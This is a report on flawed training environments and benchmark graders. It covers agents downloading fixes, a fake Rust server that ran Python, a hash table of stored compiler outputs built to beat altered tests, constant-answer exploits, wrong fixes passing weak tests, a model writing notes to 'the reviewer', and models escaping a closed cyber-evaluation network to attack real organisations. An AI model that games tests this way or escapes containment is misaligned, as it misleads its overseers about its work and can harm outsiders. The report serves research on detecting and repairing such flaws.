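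The 24 sessions that downloaded the project or the fix earned about 13.9 points in total (24 × 0.58), and the other 42 earned about 2.1 (42 × 0.05), so the first group received 87 per cent of the reward. Some of the gap may exist because the first group had easier tasks, but an agent that learned from these sessions would mainly learn to download. In SWE-rebench V2, such downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

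Many tasks have to download software during setup, so the company couldn't disconnect every sandbox. Instead, it built a filter outside the sandbox that checks each request's address and type. An environment can use loose rules during setup and switch to strict ones before the agent's first command.

Writing the strict rules requires knowledge of each task. For projects written in Go, the public package service also supplies any later commit of the project the agent is supposed to fix. Copies of the project under other owners' names contain the same releases. The rules therefore have to block the project and its copies while still allowing the packages the task needs.

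The filter can't remove what the model already knows. In an environment about betting on cricket matches, the agents won 61.8 per cent of their bets, although the market's odds implied they would win 57.5 per cent. General Reasoning thinks the model may have remembered the results of past matches. In a catastrophe insurance simulator, General Reasoning altered the historical storms slightly so that agents could not recognise the year.

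### A "Rust" server that ran Python

In one group of environments, agents have to write a large program from scratch in a given language, and hidden tests check how the program behaves. One task was to rebuild Redis, a database server, in Rust. An organisation of agents submitted a Rust program that did nothing except start a server written in Python.

General Reasoning had anticipated this kind of exploit. The grader was supposed to run each program in a jail, a restricted space where it could not start other software. But the tool that creates the jail had never worked in these sandboxes, and each time it failed, the grader ran the program without a jail and gave no warning. A copy of Python also remained in the sandbox, outside the folders where the system normally looks for programs.

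The designers had therefore thought of the exploit but had not checked that their defence worked. A test program that tried to start another program from inside the jail would probably have revealed the failure before training began.

Agents found other ways to avoid writing the code. One agent copied a Markdown library from Go's source files and presented it as a new parser. A C compiler produced programs that called gcc, an existing compiler, to do the work. A Python version of Git left the difficult job of merging three versions of a file to a standard tool.

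Making the jail compulsory would have created another loophole, because an agent could break the jail on purpose and the resulting error would end the session without a grade. The company instead checks the source code and how the program is built. For Rust, it bans code that bypasses the language's safety rules, forbids the system functions that start other programs, and allows only approved libraries. Each language needs its own version of these rules.

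### A table of stored answers

The run's most elaborate case of special-casing tests also occurred in a task to write a C compiler. The agents could read C programs that the grader would use as tests. They had access to gcc because the environment needed parts of it to produce finished programs, so an agent could run gcc on every test program and record the correct output.

The designers had expected agents to store answers, so the grader also used altered copies of the test programs, with different variable names and spacing. One agent got around this in three steps:

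1. It removed the comments and spacing from each test program and replaced every name with the same placeholder.
2. It calculated a short code, called a hash, from what was left.
3. It stored gcc's output for the program under that hash.

The lines `total = price + 12;` and `x = y + 12;` both become `_ = _ + 12;`, so they have the same hash. All 518 altered programs matched entries in the table. The submission scored 1,247 points, more than four times the best honest score of 289.

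General Reasoning then changed the programs in ways that this simplification does not undo, such as writing 12 in another number format or adding unnecessary brackets. The table did not match 98.6 per cent of the changed programs. But an agent could learn to undo those changes too, and the company thinks the only complete fix is to generate new test programs for every build.

### Why a constant answer can beat honest work

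Some graders gave high scores to submissions that returned the same answer every time. One task was to write a graphics driver, which has to compile small programs called shaders and report an error if a shader is faulty. The correct result was an error in 93 per cent of the visible compilation tests, so a driver could pass that many by rejecting every shader.

The three best submissions scored between 0.71 and 0.76 overall, and about 80 per cent of that came from always reporting failure. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In another environment, a program that printed "error" for every input earned 75 per cent of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly that score.

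One solution is to measure how well the submission tells the two kinds of case apart. Youden's J does this:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For the graphics driver, sensitivity is the share of faulty shaders that it rejects, and specificity is the share of sound shaders that it accepts. J is 0 for a driver that rejects everything (sensitivity 1, specificity 0) and for one that accepts everything (sensitivity 0, specificity 1). More generally, if a driver ignores the shader and rejects it with probability q, its expected sensitivity is q and its expected specificity is 1 − q. These add up to 1, so the expected J is 0 for any q.

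Multiplying the two shares instead still rewards random guessing. One of the run's environments did this in a task that involved checking cryptographic data, some of it valid and some invalid. The grader multiplied the pass rates for the two kinds, so a constant answer scores zero because one of the rates is zero. But an agent that randomly answers "valid" with probability q scores q(1 − q) on average, which reaches a quarter when q is one half.

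The table compares the three methods when 93 per cent of cases are faulty.

| Method of answering | Accuracy | Product of the two rates | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| Always accept | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Honest work, right 90% of the time on both kinds | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

When scored by accuracy, the driver that rejects everything ranks above honest work that is right nine times in ten. Scoring by the product corrects this but still rewards guessing. General Reasoning simulated an agent that tossed coins in the cryptography environment, and it scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial reference implementation. The company reports this only as a simulation, so it is possible that no real agent used the exploit.

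Youden's J can reward guessing when a grader applies it to small groups of cases and raises negative scores to zero. Suppose a group has one valid and one invalid case, and someone judges each by tossing a coin. They get both right a quarter of the time, for a J of 1, and both wrong a quarter of the time, for a J of −1. Otherwise J is 0. The average is zero if the grader keeps the negative scores, but 0.25 if it raises them to zero.

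A lazy answer can also vary with the question. In a chemistry task, agents had to name the starting materials for a given product, and the grader measured how closely their answer resembled the true materials. A product has much the same structure as the materials it is made from, so an agent that submitted the product itself scored 0.67. Genuine attempts that were wrong averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

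The company now tests that four trivial baselines score about zero: submissions that always pass, always fail, return nothing or return a constant. Makers can run them before any training. Sixteen repositories needed repairs of this kind, so the check before launch probably did not include these baselines for every environment.

### How thorough an auditor the model was

General Reasoning concludes that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", where the policy is the model being trained, because many of the kinds of flaw it found were first noticed in rollouts rather than in code review. Some of the cases support this. A reviewer reading the Redis grader would have seen a jail but might not have learned that it never worked. Few reviewers would have thought of the lookup table that survived name changes.

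The company does not report how many flaws its reviewers found before training. Its counts cover only problems that the rollout audits revealed, so they can't show whether the reviews or the audits found more. During the run, agents exploited the flaws, but the auditors still had to recognise the exploits. An exploit that earned a middling score and used no suspicious commands could have escaped all four checks.

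The agents also saw only 1.4 per cent of the training distribution, since the run used 30,509 of the environments' approximately 2.2 million tasks. A flaw in software shared by a whole environment would probably show up in that sample, but a wrong answer key for a single task usually would not. A more capable model or a longer run might also have revealed other exploits.

The drawback of relying on the policy to find flaws is that it earns reward from each one until someone notices. General Reasoning doesn't estimate how much reward its model earned this way, but it cites Anthropic's finding that learned hacks can lead to wider misalignment. The model's average score on 16 benchmarks it had not trained on still rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. Nobody can tell how much the repairs contributed to this gain without a second run that left the flaws in place.

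### One company's account of its own repairs

General Reasoning has a commercial interest in the subject. It runs OpenReward, a hosting platform that listed more than 330 environments at its public beta launch, according to AI Engineer's company profile, *General Reasoning*. It also plans to release repaired versions of popular public environments, so it benefits if developers believe the originals are unreliable. But it also describes embarrassing failures in its own software, such as the jail that never worked.

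Independent reports support the company's account of leaks through version history and the network, but the company is the only source for the other totals. The 305 repairs don't equal 305 flaws, because one fix may have dealt with several flaws or only part of one. Some fixes also corrected earlier ones, since the company found that its new defences sometimes blocked honest work.

The company's totals combine fixes to its own environments with fixes to public ones, and human-written environments with machine-written ones, so readers can't tell whether any of these kinds had fewer flaws. The company had expertise in environments and had checked these before training, but it still found dozens that leaked part of the answer once agents were using them.

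## Coding training data in which tests rewarded wrong fixes

General Reasoning could repair its environments while its model was still training, but many developers train on rollouts that someone else collected earlier. They take a strong model's attempts at coding tasks, keep those that pass the tests, and train a weaker model to imitate them. The tests act as the reward because they determine which attempts the weaker model imitates, although this isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense. A wrong fix that passes the tests therefore becomes a training example.

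Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran accepted patches alongside the reference solution to find wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded. The paper first appeared in June 2026. Its third version, from November, covers three sets of training data and several newer benchmarks.

### Running a patch beside the human fix

Rajan began with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that 93 developers had screened. The check has five steps:

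1. A language model acts as the attacker. Rajan shows it the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the opening 30 lines of the human fix, and asks for up to three patches that pass those tests but leave the issue unsolved.
2. SWE-bench's own grader runs the patches that the attacker is fairly confident about. Those that pass go on to the next step.
3. A program compares the changed lines with those of the human fix, ignoring spacing and comments, and removes copies.
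4. A second model writes a probe, a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. It marks which of these inputs the issue describes.
5. The probe runs twice on the human fix, to exclude inputs whose results vary by themselves, and once on each patch.

Rajan calls a task hackable if any passing patch gives a different result from the human fix on any input.

The text comparison misses a fix that does the same thing as the human fix but uses different code. In one Django task, the code has to turn a memoryview, a Python object that gives access to stored data, into plain bytes. The human fix calls `bytes(value)`, and one of the attacker's patches calls `value.tobytes()`, which gives the same result. Only the probe showed that this patch was correct. Another patch for the same task returned the text "memoryview" whatever the data contained, and the tests accepted that too.

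A patch that behaves differently from the human fix can still be correct, because the human fix may do more than the issue asks. In another Django task, a function should return an empty dictionary when given an empty list of fields. One patch handled only that case, which is defensible, while the human fix also handles other empty collections that the issue doesn't mention. Rajan therefore also gives a stricter count, which includes only tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the issue describes. Even these differences may be harmless, such as a change in the order of the results.

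### How the rate depends on the attacker

The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 127 patches, and 25 of them, spread across 14 tasks, passed the tests. On three of those tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the human fix, so 11 of the 49 tasks were hackable. Rajan then gave the same instructions to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in three runs, and repeated those runs without showing it the human fix. The table gives percentages of the 49 tasks, and the Sonnet 5.5 figures are averages over three runs.

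| Attacker | A patch passed the tests | A passing patch differed from the human fix | It differed on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6 | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, human fix withheld | 49.0 | 32.0 | 10.2 |

Every row used the same tests, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The rate also rises with the number of attempts. Sonnet 5.5 found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run, but 35 across all three runs combined.

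The bottom row is the closest to training, where an agent doesn't have the human fix, although this attacker could still read the tests. Nearly a third of its passing patches (28 of 91) were the human fix itself, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see which fix to avoid. If a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one, and the model may also have memorised some of these well-known fixes. An audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would have included these correct fixes.

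The sample is also narrow. Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the data set and dropped one whose human fix failed in the grader. The remaining 49 all come from two projects, Django and astropy.

Rajan also tested whether weak tests raise published scores. In 134 public sets of SWE-bench results, agents' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in its first run than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Most of this gap can be explained by some tasks being easier to pass, perhaps because others have tests that reject correct work. All 28 were among the 32 tasks on which the attacker could pass the tests at all, and those 32 show almost the same gap. With all three attacker runs combined, the hackable tasks still had higher pass rates than other passable ones, but only four passable tasks were not hackable, so the evidence for a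 separate effect of weak tests is modest.

### Wrong fixes in three training sets

The first training set comes from *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025). The team made about 50,000 tasks by inserting bugs into the working code of 128 Python projects. Language models wrote some of the bugs, and a program made others, for example by changing an operator or removing a loop. The team kept a bug if it broke at least one of the project's existing tests, and those tests became the grader. A language model then wrote the bug report. People spent about 20 hours in total checking how to install each project and how to read its test output, but they did not review the tasks one by one.

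Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in which Anthropic had found special-casing, then made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks and passed 36 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 of the passing rollouts, with at most three per task. It solved 40.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a record at the time for models that anyone can download.

Rajan needed no attacker here, because the patches had already passed. The reference solution was the reverse of the inserted bug. Of 3,973 patches that Rajan could extract, 280 matched it. From the others, Rajan chose one per task in 12 projects and got usable probe results for 873:

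- 530 (60.7 per cent) differed from the reference on some input
- 169 (19.4 per cent) differed on an input that the bug report describes
- 60 (6.9 per cent) were wrong fixes, in the judgement of Claude Opus 5.5, which read the report, both patches and the probe results

Opus judged 60 of the 169 fixes wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model, which did not see Opus's verdicts, agreed that 56 of the 60 were wrong and called 32 more wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4 per cent if both models must call a fix wrong, and 10.5 per cent if one is enough. These rates, like the 6.9 per cent from Opus alone, exclude patches whose text matches the reference exactly. Including those patches lowers the 6.9 per cent to about 6.4.

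Some of the wrong fixes special-cased the tests. One skipped the position in a nested data structure that the test checked, `root[4]['b'][2]`. Another checked for the tests' random-number seeds and returned answers from a table. Other fixes were careless rather than tailored to the tests, such as a patch to a login system that removed the check that requests arrive over an encrypted connection. The weaker model trained on these patches as examples of good work.

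The check also exposed a second type of flaw, in which the machine-written bug report and the reference implied different tasks. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the report more closely than the reference did.

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, built the second training set from real code changes. A model wrote the task descriptions, and the team generated tests for changes that had none. Of 485 rollouts with usable probe results, 81 (16.7 per cent) differed from the original change on a described input, and Opus judged 26 (5.4 per cent) wrong. One of them set a website's cookie for every subdomain even when the user had chosen the setting that should prevent this. (R2E-Gym had cruder faults too, since *Avalon-M1* reports tasks with empty problem statements.)

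The third set is NVIDIA's collection of rollouts. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes an earlier version of it. Rajan sampled rollouts on tasks from *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collected the tasks automatically from human pull requests and filtered them without manual verification. Rajan found 9 wrong fixes in 384 rollouts, or 2.3 per cent. In two of the nine tasks, the tests check only unrelated work that the original programmer had included in the same pull request, so a patch that ignores the issue earns full reward.

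The same procedure produced the figures of 6.9 and 5.4 per cent, and the difference between them could be due to chance. The 2.3 per cent figure comes from a stricter procedure, which counted a fix as wrong only if two models both flagged it and a further review confirmed it. If all the fixes flagged by only one model were also wrong, the rate would be 4.4 per cent.

Rajan also applied the stricter procedure to the roughly 4,100 SWE-smith rollouts that the first pass had not covered and found 264 more wrong fixes, or about 6 per cent. This rate allows a fairer comparison with NVIDIA's collection and suggests that the collection does contain a smaller share of wrong fixes, though Rajan sampled the two sets differently.

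Rajan did not measure how much the wrong fixes harmed the models trained on them, so the effect is unclear. The paper cites an experiment on short Python problems in which training with leaky tests changed later results by only 0.20 points. It also cites the Arctic-SWE developers, who report gains from strengthening the tests in several training sets, including R2E-Gym.

### Attacks on newer benchmarks

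Rajan then used Sonnet 5.5 to attack four benchmarks from 2026. On most tasks, the model got one attempt without seeing the tests and one after reading them. Under a stricter rule than before, a patch that passed the benchmark's tests counted as a hack only if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 did worst, with hacks on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One task asks for code that rewrites database queries, and the attacker's patch was a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another asks for a security setting that rejects untrusted arguments, and the patch rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. On 35 more tasks, a patch passed the tests, but the probes didn't show whether it was correct. Dan and colleagues left the tests almost unchanged when they repaired the benchmark, which probably explains many of these hacks.

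The other three did better. DeepSWE, whose makers wrote its tasks and tests from scratch, had 9 hackable tasks out of 112. Terminal-Bench 4.1 had 2 out of 62, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results, had 1 out of 67. In the last two, the attacker beat the tasks only after reading their graders.

Wrong passes were rarer when nobody had told the agents to cheat. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE's public leaderboard and confirmed that 12 (0.9 per cent) were wrong. Four of 142 passing attempts on Terminal-Bench 2 were wrong, and the graders that accepted them were still unfixed in version 2.1.

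For Terminal-Bench-Science, Rajan also used a more persistent attacker. This agent had an hour per task to work out how the grader might work, build an imitation of it and try at least three kinds of attack. It was not allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading, and it passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. This is the most favourable result in the audit, though the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent.

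Rajan then used a simpler test and found weaknesses that the persistent attacker had missed. He took the reference solutions' outputs on 40 of the science tasks and corrupted them in known ways, such as by rescaling numbers or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks when every location was replaced with NaN ("not a number"). The attacker had finished four of these five tasks and scored zero on all four.

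### Errors in the audit and in automated repair

The first version of Rajan's paper gave a hackability rate of 28.6 per cent for SWE-bench Verified. That figure included three tasks that the attacker could pass only with the human fix, and removing them gives the current 22.4 per cent. The first version also reported repairing 9 of 11 flawed tasks, which was much less accurate than its hackability rate.

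In the repair procedure, one model wrote a new test to reject an exploit, and another judged whether it would. Rajan later ran the tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the human fix, 65 (61.9 per cent) rejected it. One required a Django function to decode special characters, although the function is meant to encode them. Adding such a test to a grader would remove a false pass but make every correct solution fail.

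The judge often approved tests that did not work. It approved 92 pairs of test and exploit, and running the code gave a conclusive result for 61 of them. The test worked as intended in 31 of those pairs, rejected the human fix in 14, and accepted both the fix and the exploit in 16. In the one comparison that used the right exploits throughout, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

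That qualification is needed because the other repair runs had a bug. They looked up exploits by position in a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits they targeted were not the ones Rajan had confirmed. A second script dropped any part of a patch that didn't fit the code and ran the tests on the rest. Neither fault produced an error message, and Rajan found both only by running the repairs.

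The later versions accept a repair only if the new test passes on the reference and fails on the wrong fix. Rajan obtained such tests for all nine wrong fixes found in NVIDIA's data and for 290 of the 324 found in SWE-smith's. No test met both conditions for the other 34.

These corrections make the third version more credible than the first, but it still has only one author and relies heavily on one family of models. Claude models wrote the attacks and probes and made every judgement that a training example was wrong. A person read only the 20 patches that the text comparison had left from the first attack. Those readings matched the probe results on which patches behaved like the human fix, but there is no similar check on the 6.9 per cent. Several Claude models may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker support than agreement with a person would be. The probes also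 miss differences on inputs they don't try, so the true rate could be higher.

### TestJack's much higher rates

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a far higher share of wrong passes. They examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks and rejected 34.4 per cent. For each attempt, one model agent listed the task's requirements and wrote tests for any that the patch might violate. The researchers rejected a patch only if it failed a test that the reference solution passed, and a second agent agreed that the instructions required the behaviour being tested.

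The rate was 7.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2 per cent on the original SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5 per cent on DeepSWE. Rajan had confirmed only 0.9 per cent on DeepSWE. The two studies used different versions of the benchmark and different attempts, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. In Rajan's sample, 542 of the 1,344 passing patches (40 per cent) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to TestJack's 43.5 per cent. Two models both judged only 47 of these wrong, and the final review confirmed 12 and left 15 undecided. The studies therefore seem to find differences about equally often but to differ on which ones are errors.

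Some of TestJack's rejections are hard to dispute. One task, from the music server Navidrome, asks the agent to store the paths of album images in the database. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that refers to a new database column but never created the column. The patch passed because the benchmark ran a single test, which checked only that the program finds an image file in a folder. Navidrome's own database tests fail on the patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

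Other cases depend on how one reads the task. After a set number of successful checks, Updo, a website monitor, has to report that a site has recovered and how many checks succeeded. The task instructions don't specify whether the count resets to zero before or after the report. The reference solution reports 0, and all seven passing attempts reported 2. Yao and colleagues do not treat this as an error, because they excuse a patch for missing a requirement that is unstated and that most models skip. They found at least one such ambiguity in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

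TestJack's verdicts can be unstable. A reduced version of the method examines a few attempts at each task in depth and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three of the benchmarks, it rejected 1,863 attempts, only 49 per cent of which the full method had also rejected. Either the full method missed many wrong patches or the reused tests rejected acceptable ones. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear instructions, which would mean that many of the extra rejections were unfair.

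When the tests are written also matters, because tests written before any patch is submitted can catch only the mistakes that their author, human or machine, anticipated. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens a benchmark's tests in advance, partly by generating plausible wrong patches for the new tests to reject. On the same three benchmarks, its tests rejected 8.5 per cent of the passing attempts, compared with 43 per cent for the full TestJack method.

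DeepSWE had nearly six times the rejection rate of SWE-bench Verified, even though its tests were written specifically to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks. Yao and colleagues conclude that careful test design does not remove the problem. Task length may also contribute to the difference. A DeepSWE task can list many requirements for a whole new feature, while a typical SWE-bench issue describes one bug, so a DeepSWE patch can fail in more ways and its tests have more to cover.

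## How the flaws were found and why reviewers missed them

Nearly all the designers in these eight cases had checked something before release. The table lists what they checked and what they missed. Where a case covers many environments, the entries describe the best-documented ones. Times run from first use to the first report of the flaw.

| Case | Checked before release | Missed | Grading error | Time in use before discovery | Exposed by | Repair |
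|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated bodies | Little on record; ordinary motion looked right | Physics errors in very fast or unusual movements | False pass | Mostly unrecorded; about 380 million games for box surfing | Researchers who saw odd movements | Better integrators and collision code; box surfing stayed |
| Atari games | The game companies' own testing, presumably on people | Scoring bugs; games that never varied | Mostly false pass | Five to six years for Q\*bert | Researchers who watched high-scoring agents | Sticky actions; some researchers excluded known tricks |
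| SWE-bench Verified | Three developers rated every task | Tests that demanded unstated details or accepted wrong fixes | Both | Up to 18 months | Engineers who examined tasks that o3 kept failing; extra tests by a language model | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| Repository history | Issue texts, tests and, later, many rollouts | Later commits left in the sandbox | Neither, since the copied fix was correct | About two years | A researcher at Meta who reported an agent's run | New sandboxes, though old copies stayed in use |
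| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coding tasks | Unpublished | Graders that rewarded code written to fit the tests | False pass | Most of one training run | Classifiers that searched training transcripts | Changes to training that Anthropic did not describe |
| Agent benchmark graders | Varied; Sakana compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's | Agents could read or alter what the grader relied on | Mostly false pass | At most four days after publication for Sakana; mostly unrecorded for others | Outside readers and automated attackers | Stricter graders, some moved out of the agent's reach |
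| *Avalon-M1* | An audit that the company does not describe | Leaked answers, a jail that never worked, constant answers that scored well | Both | One training run or less for the company's own environments | Audits of rollouts every one to three days | 305 repairs |
| Coding training data | For SWE-smith, installation and the reading of test output | Wrong fixes that passed weak tests | False pass | More than a year for SWE-smith | A researcher who ran patches beside the reference solutions | New tests for most of the confirmed wrong fixes |

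Flaws were found fastest where someone was already looking for them, as at Anthropic and General Reasoning. The times in the table probably understate how long discovery takes, because the table leaves out flaws that nobody has found yet.

### What the checks left out

Most checks covered the behaviour the designers expected, such as the animal-like speeds Sims had in mind for his creatures. This is a sensible way to find the faults an ordinary user would meet, but agents in training also do things an ordinary user wouldn't.

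Other flaws came from combining parts that worked well separately, like the two rules that together made box surfing possible. Checking combinations takes far more work than checking parts. An environment with 40 rules has 780 pairs, and hardly any of them seem worth testing.

Sometimes the makers foresaw the problem but trusted a safeguard that didn't work, such as the jail in the Redis task or the script meant to remove later commits from SWE-bench's sandboxes. A safeguard that doesn't work may be worse than none, because people who trust it have less reason to check for the problem.

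The agents of the time could not reach some flaws, such as the faulty score counter in Montezuma's Revenge. The results of a trial with the current model can therefore become outdated when a better model arrives, even if the environment hasn't changed.

Flaws can also get through when reviewers have too much work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems began to arrive faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software the environments shared, flagged over a tenth of them for repair, and required each repaired environment to pass a new review before it returned to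 training.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't explain why the reviewers made this mistake, but reviewers who have seen many false alarms may come to expect them.

### The chance of seeing a rare exploit

Suppose that an agent stumbles on an exploit by chance once in 100,000 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a task. A reviewer watches 1,000 episodes before training starts. The chance that the exploit appears in at least one of them is:

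1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

That is about 1 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the reviewer would have to watch about 300,000 episodes, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

A training run of 10 million episodes would contain about 100 examples of the exploit even if the agent learned nothing from them. But each example earns reward, so training makes the exploit more frequent. If its frequency doubles at regular intervals, it appears in about one episode in 780 after seven doublings and in most episodes after about sixteen. A reviewer who read 1,000 episodes just after the seventh doubling would have a 72 per cent chance of seeing it. Reviewers are therefore far more likely to find the exploit by reading rollouts during training than before it, though by then the agent has started to learn the exploit.

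These numbers are invented, and they are based on the assumption that anyone who sees the exploit will recognise it, which overstates the reviewer's chance of catching it. They also apply only to exploits found by chance. A deliberate attacker such as BenchJack can be much better at finding them.

### More capable agents and faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt provided early controlled evidence that more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards across four environments: simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a faulty reward and then scored it on the true one. They varied capability mainly through the size of the agent's neural network, which they changed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.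 In some tests they instead changed the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

Five of the nine faulty rewards led agents to score worse on the true reward. In four of those five cases, the score dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls a car that has to join a highway. The true reward favours short journeys, but the faulty one measures the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Stopping can raise the average speed. Suppose that the merging car and 20 others would all travel at 20 metres per second. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 22, the average rises to (20 × 22 + 0)/21, or about 21, even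 though one driver is stuck on the ramp.

The small networks' behaviour gave no sign of this. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks also behaved differently, imposing restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. The faulty reward left out the political cost of doing so.

Comparing the faulty and true rewards on sample rollouts might not have alerted a designer to the problem. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two rewards were strongly correlated, and the correlation was negative in only one of the four tasks they checked, the merging task. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had approved, but every detector they reported performed close to chance on at least one task.

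The researchers wrote the faults in the nine rewards on purpose, so these aren't examples of missed flaws. Four of the nine rewards did no harm, so greater capability doesn't always make matters worse. In one Riverraid task, the agent earned reward for surviving as long as possible with as few shots as possible, and larger networks also scored better in the actual game. But some agents in this task exploited an unplanned flaw, a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game kept running.

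The agents in these experiments had learned only to raise a reward, so an agent that could exploit a fault would do so. The more capable language models in *ImpossibleBench* generally cheated more, even though developers also train language models to follow instructions and avoid harm. That training could lead a more capable model to use fewer exploits even if it finds more.

METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR tried to estimate the length of task, in human working hours, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure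 robust, and notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

Newer models do not always behave worse. In the security exercise that Anthropic added to its tests, which had no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the rates imply for real systems.

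### Flaws that behaviour does not reveal

Developers often discover exploits by noticing an agent's odd behavior. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

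False rejections are harder to notice. Suppose an agent can solve 70 per cent of a benchmark's tasks when the grading is fair. If the grader rejects a tenth of the agent's correct answers, the score falls to 63 per cent. If it instead accepts one in twenty of the wrong answers, the score rises to 71.5 per cent. Neither score would make anyone suspicious, because a slightly weaker or stronger agent could have earned it under fair grading. OpenAI audited the tests in SWE-bench Verified only after progress on the benchmark had slowed.

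A flaw can also reduce the evidence that reviewers rely on. Anthropic discovered that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning. The company tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to conceal how it reached a decision. If it did, reviewers would find fewer signs of reward hacking in the model's transcripts, even if the model hacked just as often. For a similar reason, METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, and said it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less.

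People found the less visible flaws by checking the environment against something other than the agent's behaviour. A user printed Ant's observations and saw 84 zeros, and Rajan ran reference solutions alongside patches that had already passed. Such checks take time, and the scores don't show where they are needed.

### Cyber evaluations with an open internet connection

In 2026 a fault that had gone unnoticed for months affected tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. The tests were hacking exercises built by Irregular, an evaluation company. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional organisation's systems inside a network that was supposed to be closed. In a small number of runs, models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of real organisations. This flaw was in containment rather than grading, but the designers had missed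 it too.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access, and neither company knew that they did. Irregular also thought that the name of one fictional company was not in use, as it describes in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its staff normally check for this, but they overlooked a little-known website with the same name, which several models then attacked. The open connection was the more basic flaw, because the name would have been harmless on a closed network and some of Anthropic's incidents involved no such coincidence.

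The accounts differ on why the connection was open. Anthropic and OpenAI describe a misconfiguration. Irregular agrees that the access was unintentional, but adds that realistic exercises sometimes need the internet. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the exercises would run. Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, while Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

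The fault went undiscovered for at least six months. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from another test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own transcripts two days later, and within a day it had found three incidents. The two affected organisations that it could reach had not noticed anything.

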